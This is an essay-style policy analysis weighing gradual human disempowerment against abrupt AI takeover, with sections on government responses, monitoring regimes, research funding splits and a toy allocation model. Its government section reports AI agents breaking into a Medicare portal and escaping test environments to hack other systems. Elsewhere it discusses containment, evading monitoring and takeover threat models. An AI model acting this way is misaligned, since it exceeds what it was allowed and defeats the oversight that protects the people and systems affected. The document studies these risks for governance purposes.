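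Slow dangers don't always need a disaster to get officials' attention. Kingdon thought that officials also notice problems through indicators, such as a rising death rate, and through feedback on existing programmes. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe policy as staying stable for years and then changing in bursts, often because people start to see an issue differently or critics find a more sympathetic court or committee. American nuclear power was already losing political support before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which sped up the decline.

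Labour's share of income and the other measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose could be indicators of this kind for AI. But somebody has to publish an indicator regularly, and other people have to debate what it means.

### Three government responses in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning stricter rules.

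The breach fits Birkland's idea that a small event can matter because it suggests worse ones are possible. The three-month delay fits that idea less well, and it is a good argument for faster notification. But Australia would gain little by copying California's reporting rule, because the breach probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident unless it had injured someone or the agent had deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring. A break-in also gives no one a reason to ask how many decisions about patients Medicare could lawfully hand to AI over the next twenty years.

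Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate advanced models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers think a research exemption protects this kind of testing. The investigations would examine containment, which bears directly on the risk of an abrupt takeover. They would give less attention to the code's wider examples, such as economic security and concentration of power, because no agent's escape has involved them.

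Britain's response is broader and much less binding. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, a fear of sudden growth in capability.

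"Humans must always keep control" could still apply to gradual disempowerment, depending on what the compact means by oversight. If a person who signs whatever the AI recommends counts as overseeing it, the compact would permit nearly everything that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The compact's four subjects do not include jobs, ownership or how much influence people keep. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, so the compact may be Britain's main answer for some time.

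### Central control and distributed monitoring

Kasirzadeh proposes one tiered framework with separate arrangements for the two kinds of danger. For decisive risks, she wants central control like the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developing it and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she wants many oversight bodies, each watching one sector and sharing what it finds, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

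The division makes sense because an agency that can shut down a training run has little idea whether nurses still question an AI's advice, while a health regulator could find out. Parts of this arrangement already exist. New York's AI office is part of the state's financial regulator and can pass reports to other agencies, although for now those reports cover only sudden harm.

The comparison with banking also suggests a weakness in distributed monitoring. Before 2008, many regulators each watched their own part of the financial system, and danger built up in the gaps between their areas. The United States and the EU then created bodies to look at the system as a whole. Distributed monitoring of AI would probably need a similar body to combine the findings, and that body would need the power to act on them. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU code warned that scanning the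 frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the Commission's AI Office.

Under central control, an agency that could stop any company from training a powerful model would be an obvious target for the small groups that Davidson fears might use AI to seize power. Courts and parliaments constrain other powerful agencies and could constrain this one too, but gradual disempowerment would weaken those institutions.

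### Does the law need an event?

There are practical arguments for SB 53's single-incident rule. A company needs to know in advance what it must assess, and a 15-day reporting deadline needs a start date. An attack has a date, victims and a log of what the model did. If a million people slowly became worse at judging evidence, no court could determine which company's model was responsible, or whether AI was responsible at all. A vague duty to prevent social harm would also give officials wide power over companies they disliked.

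This is a strong defence of the rule for incident reports and fines, but a much weaker reason to leave slow harm out of risk assessments, which already consist of forecasts. Other laws regulate slow harm without waiting for an event. The American limit on lead in outdoor air applies to a three-month average, and nobody has to prove which factory harmed which child. Banks must hold enough capital even when nothing has gone wrong.

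A similar rule for AI could require large hospitals, banks and public agencies to plant known errors in the AI recommendations their staff review, with safeguards so that none reaches a patient or customer, and to publish how many the staff catch. If staff caught 60 per cent of the planted errors in one year and 15 per cent five years later, they would clearly be checking less well, whereas a fall in the rate of overruled decisions may only mean that the AI has improved. A regulator could then require training, or fewer cases per reviewer, before any patient had died.

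Such a rule would apply to the organisations that use AI, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the companies that build it. This difference is a better excuse for the laws' narrow definitions than the difficulty of proof, because AI developers don't decide how many doctors a hospital keeps.

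## Dividing research effort between sudden and slow risks

Researchers trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have to decide which kind to work on. If they expect an abrupt takeover, they need to develop AI systems that reliably pursue what their developers intend, and ways to catch and contain the ones that don't. Researchers who expect people to lose influence slowly need to find out how much influence people still have, and how institutions could keep serving people whose work they no longer need.

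### What each danger asks of researchers

Most of the work on abrupt takeover has to succeed before any system is capable of taking over. Alignment researchers look for training methods that give models the intended goals, and interpretability researchers study models' inner workings for signs of hidden ones. Testers measure whether a model could break into computer networks or help to make a weapon, and security staff try to prevent the model from being stolen or escaping. According to Kulveit and colleagues, concern about deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover has motivated most of the existing work on existential risk from AI, in both computer science and government policy.

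This work might do little good if people lost their influence even though every AI system did what its user asked. For that case, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence and aligning whole systems. The measurements would include AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital, and AI's role in lobbying, which could reveal whether economic power was turning into political power. The limits could include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and a progressive tax on AI revenue to help pay to keep people in important sectors.

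Proposals for strengthening people's influence include faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and a requirement that AI-written law and science remain understandable to people. Aligning whole systems means working out how a civilisation of people, institutions and AI could keep serving people, and this hardly exists as a research field.

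Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed limits on AI would mostly buy time. The limits would reduce AI's benefits, and the greater the loss, the harder companies will try to get around them. The researchers also say they don't yet have a concrete plan or a convincing picture of what success would look like.

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas published a long list of research projects. Historians could study how Norway avoided becoming a rentier state, or how the British aristocracy lost power with so little bloodshed. Programmers could simulate hundreds of AI agents and watch how ideas spread among them. Douglas thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of these in 10 to 20 hours, which suggests the subject is very new. He promised comments to the first ten people who sent him a one-page plan, and had received seven plans when he last updated the post.

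### Where the people and the money go

Nobody seems to publish figures that divide AI safety work between sudden and slow risks, so any split has to be a rough count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time-equivalent people worked on AI safety that year, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. Its staff estimates for individual organisations include a total of 100 people at three groups that test models for dangerous behaviour: METR, Apollo Research and a technical team at the UK AI Security Institute.

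Four groups on the list come closest to working on a slow loss of influence. They are Kulveit's group, ACS (5 people); the AI Objectives Institute (16), where another co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" has worked; Forethought (8), which studies how society might handle very capable AI; and Formation Research (2), which studies how bad arrangements could become permanent. Together they have 31 people, or just under 3 per cent. Adding the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study AI's effects on society today, brings the share to between 5 and 6 per cent.

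These percentages are rough, because the staff numbers are one person's estimates from team pages and LinkedIn, and the categories don't always fit. For example, David Krueger co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", but his 15-person group is listed under the safety of reinforcement learning, a training method. The list also leaves out the economists and political scientists who study automation without calling it AI safety, and who may know more about a slow loss of influence than most of the people on the list.

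Funding follows a similar pattern. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a grantmaker, covers 13 funders. Together they expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025, though some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put its commitments to technical safety, security and building the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

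Only a few of the 13 funders name slow harms or concentrated power among their main concerns. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which expects to give about $10 million this year, lists both. The Transformative AI Fund, at $4 million, includes how to govern a world that already has human-level AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has separate tracks for freedom and fairness. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that AI makes it easier for people who want to control others to do so. SFF had planned to give $2 million to $4 million through the freedom track this year but recommended $31 million, plus $8 million for fairness.

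Together these come to about $53 million, or 3 per cent of the total. That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three. It includes all grants from these funds and tracks, even those for work on sudden dangers, and leaves out whatever the larger funders spend on slow ones. For example, Coefficient Giving is paying Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years, and Epoch AI is adding research on the economics of AI. The OpenAI Foundation is also planning a separate programme on AI's economic effects.

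A small share of research effort isn't necessarily too small. David Duvenaud told Wiblin that work on acute loss of control is still badly underfunded in absolute terms, and that work on aligning civilisation is even more underfunded in relative terms but much harder to make progress on. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill wanted about 15 per cent of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, to work outside its usual causes, rising to 30 per cent or more. His list of neglected subjects included gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled coups, the welfare of AI systems and the governance of space. But he warned that these subjects can't yet absorb many people because they lack organisations and fellowships to employ and train them. He compared them to AI takeover research in about 2014.

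### What "ten times less likely" covers

The most quoted number in this debate comes from Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that all humans losing power despite technical alignment being solved is a tenth as likely as "extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". He had spent a couple of days on the subject and called his notes very rough.

Davidson counts a slow loss that leaves a few dozen people in power as power concentration, and a slow loss to slightly misaligned AI as misalignment. So his guess isn't a comparison between slow catastrophes and sudden ones, and even on his own view, a good deal of slow loss falls on the side he thinks is more likely.

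Some invented numbers show how much this matters. The loss of all human power under aligned AI gets 1 point for likelihood, while extreme power concentration and catastrophe from misaligned AI get 10 each. (It is unclear from Davidson's wording whether each of these two is ten times as likely as the first, or both together are.) If only the first counts as slow, slow dangers have 1 point out of 21, or about 5 per cent. But if 3 of the points for power concentration come from ordinary competition rather than a coup, and 2 of the points for misalignment come from AI that crowds people out without seeking power, slow dangers have 6 points, or 29 per cent, even though the three estimates haven't changed.

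A funder who applies "ten times less likely" to every slow risk could therefore underrate slow loss by a large factor. Someone who counts every gradual concentration of power as gradual disempowerment could make the opposite mistake, because people who work on coups already study part of it.

### Can the slow problem wait?

Davidson's other argument would matter even if the two dangers were equally likely. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop, and the AI systems or people behind it will be working to defeat any response. A slow loss would give people years to watch the problem develop, so they would understand it far better than anyone does now, and they could use much more capable AI to help. In the extreme case, where everyone is about to lose everything, they would all have a very strong reason to fix it. Davidson concludes that most of the work on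 slow loss should wait.

This is a good argument about some of the work, but it treats the work as all of one kind.

A plan for running an economy without wages can probably wait, because nobody knows yet what that economy will look like, but measurement needs to start now. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI may shrink too subtly for anyone to detect it before people have given up their authority. It suggests that studies following the same systems over many years might reveal the loss sooner. Such studies need readings from before the change, which nobody can collect later. Farman's team could recognise the ozone hole because it had such readings.

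Some rules are also much easier to pass early, such as a ban on companies that no human owns, because no such company is rich enough yet to lobby against it. Davidson himself would ultimately want a human to own any AI-run company, unless there was strong evidence that its AI was deeply aligned. The ban is therefore a rare proposal that both sides of this argument could support now.

New fields take time to grow, whatever their budgets. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more now than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It was explaining why it wanted to spend quickly, mostly on other dangers, but the argument applies even more to a field of about 31 people. Governments then need time to act on the research, and they took decades to act on asbestos, lead and climate change.

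The most serious objection is that by then people may understand the problem but have no way to act on it. Duvenaud expects voters to elect politicians who promise to keep humans in charge, but he expects those promises to fail because competition with other countries leaves no workable policy. He also thinks governments tolerate disruptive protest partly because most people have jobs to go to. He expects that governments would restrict protest to survive if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing but free time. That is a reason to protect people's means of changing such arrangements before trying to perfect them.

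Davidson and his critics could both be right about different projects. If AI and better evidence made a year of research three times as productive in ten years' time, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance that people could still act on the results was more than one in three. At 50 per cent, a project would be worth 1.5 times as much later as now, and at 25 per cent, 0.75 times as much. Researchers should delay projects whose results people could use at any time, but not those that depend on voters still having leverage.

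### Leaving the problem to future AI

Some alignment researchers would go further than Davidson and put all the effort into alignment. They argue that aligned AI will work out how to keep people in charge, and that if alignment fails, everyone is doomed anyway.

Kulveit concedes that better thinking might solve the problem, but he replies that this view leaves out who would build the aligned AI. The more capable an AI system is, the more likely it is that a powerful company or government built it, rather than an individual who wanted a faithful personal representative. By the time they build it, weaker AI will already have spread through those institutions and made people less important to them. The institutions will decide whom the new system serves, and they will have less reason than ever to choose the public.

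His reply leaves open the possibility that future AI could help. Douglas's own best guess is that the hardest theoretical part, explaining how a civilisation and its members can keep each other in line, will have to wait for early aligned AI, though he sees no harm in trying sooner. But the reply does show that the plan depends on the AI arriving while people can still act on its advice, and on the AI working for them. Anyone relying on this plan therefore has a reason to care now about who will control the first very capable systems and what the law will require of them.

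### A toy model of the split

These disagreements are about how likely each danger is, how much research can reduce it and how much of the work can wait. A simple model combines the three. It assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of effort on a danger does the same amount of good. If x is the share of effort that goes to slow risks, the total benefit is:

benefit = S × ln(x) + F × ln(1 − x)

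S is the weight of slow risks, F is the weight of sudden ones, and x is the share of effort that goes to slow risks. Each weight is the probability of the danger multiplied by its tractability and by the fraction of the work that can't wait. In the best split, one more unit of effort does equal good on either side, so S / x = F / (1 − x), which gives x = S / (S + F). The best shares are therefore proportional to the weights. The inputs below are illustrative and assume that none of the work on sudden risks can wait.

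| Sudden risk compared with slow risk | Tractability of slow risk | Slow-risk work that can wait | Best share for slow risks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as likely | Equal | None | 9% |
| 10 times as likely | Equal | 80% | 2% |
| Equally likely | Equal | None | 50% |
| Equally likely | Equal | 80% | 17% |
| Equally likely | One fifth | None | 17% |
| Equally likely | One fifth | 80% | 4% |

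The three inputs multiply, so a tenfold change in any of them has the same effect. Probability matters most in practice because people disagree about it by the largest factor. Starting from an even split, the share of effort for slow risks falls to 9 per cent if sudden risks are 10 times as likely, but only to 17 per cent if 80 per cent of the work on slow risks can wait. Much of the disagreement about probability is about what counts as slow. If slow risks account for 6 of the 21 points, as in the earlier example, they should get 29 per cent of the effort, or 7 per cent if 80 per cent of the work on them can wait.

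The model can also be used to estimate where an extra dollar would do more good. Suppose slow risks get 3 per cent of the effort today, as rough counts suggest, and sudden risks are ten times as likely. If none of the work can wait, an extra dollar does about three times as much good on slow risks as on sudden ones. If 80 per cent of the work can wait, it does only about two thirds as much good on slow risks as on sudden ones. So someone who accepts the 10-to-1 ratio could reasonably want either more or less money for slow risks than they get now, depending on whether they accept the argument for waiting.

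Even the 2 per cent in the table would be about $37 million a year out of $1.85 billion. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, that would pay for more than 120 people, about four times as many as the four closest groups employed in 2025. The field probably couldn't hire that many good people quickly, which is a reason to build it up over several years.

The assumption of logarithmic returns is convenient, but it may overstate the value of research in a field where nobody has a plan. If the first hundred researchers in that field made no progress, the best share of effort to give it could be zero. The model also treats the two dangers as independent. If a slow loss of influence makes a takeover easier, the table's share for slow risks is too low.

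### Work that helps with both

Much useful work helps with both sudden and slow risks. Forethought's *Project Ideas*, a list of governance projects for a period of explosive growth, notes that many of them would also help with alignment. One example is making it easier for countries and companies to agree to slow the development of new technologies. More time would give alignment researchers a better chance of finishing their work and parliaments a better chance of keeping up.

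International agreements on AI need verification. Arguing against his own view, Davidson imagined two countries that can't make a deal because neither can trust the other's AI. To check it, one country's AI would have to inspect all of the other's training data and code, and the other country would refuse for fear of revealing secrets. An inspection method that protected those secrets would help countries stop a race towards superintelligence. It would also help them agree to keep people in charge of their economies, which few would do alone.

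Off switches also help with both dangers, as long as people can manage once the AI is off. According to Manifund, off switches are among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds much of SFF's giving. A hospital that regularly practises working without AI could shut down a dangerous system or take back decisions it had handed over too readily. The same practice would help it through the kind of cascading failure that Kasirzadeh describes.

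### Remedies that get in each other's way

Other measures reduce one danger and increase the other. AI that reliably obeys its owner is much less likely to attempt a takeover but would make the coups Davidson fears easier. Alignment researchers can reduce this conflict by training systems to refuse clearly illegal orders, but they would still have to decide who can change that training.

There is a similar conflict over human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues would require it for critical decisions. Davidson thinks that once there is strong evidence of deep alignment, refusing to hand control to AI that is wiser and less selfish than people could be a grave mistake. Both might accept mandatory oversight until that evidence exists. After that, they disagree about whether keeping humans in control is the right goal, and more alignment research would not settle that disagreement.

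Douglas wants developers to build AI that works with people instead of replacing them, and to test how well the two perform together. This would extend the period in which people with AI do better than AI alone. A commenter on his list doubted that it would gain much time, because the best way to make AI more helpful is often to make it more capable in general, which also makes it better at replacing people. Tests of teamwork could still be useful, but they could also speed up that replacement.

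The largest conflict is over whether to centralize AI development in a single national laboratory. Douglas guesses that this would reduce racing, and therefore the risk from misaligned AI, and would also make misuse less likely. But it might make a coup easier, weaken citizens relative to the state, and lead the rest of society to prepare less for powerful AI.

Suppose a merger of all the leading laboratories cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 6 per cent but raised the chance of permanent rule by a small group from 4 to 7 per cent. If the two outcomes can't both happen, the total risk falls only from 14 to 13 per cent. Someone who looked only at takeover would overestimate the merger's benefit fourfold. If the second risk rose to 9 per cent instead, the merger would do more harm than good.

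The laboratory's design could change these numbers considerably. Its founders could require several independent bodies to approve any major use of its systems, let outside inspectors examine whom those systems obey, and give courts and opposition parties access to equally capable AI. These safeguards would be easiest to win before the merger, while the companies and the legislature could still refuse to proceed without them.
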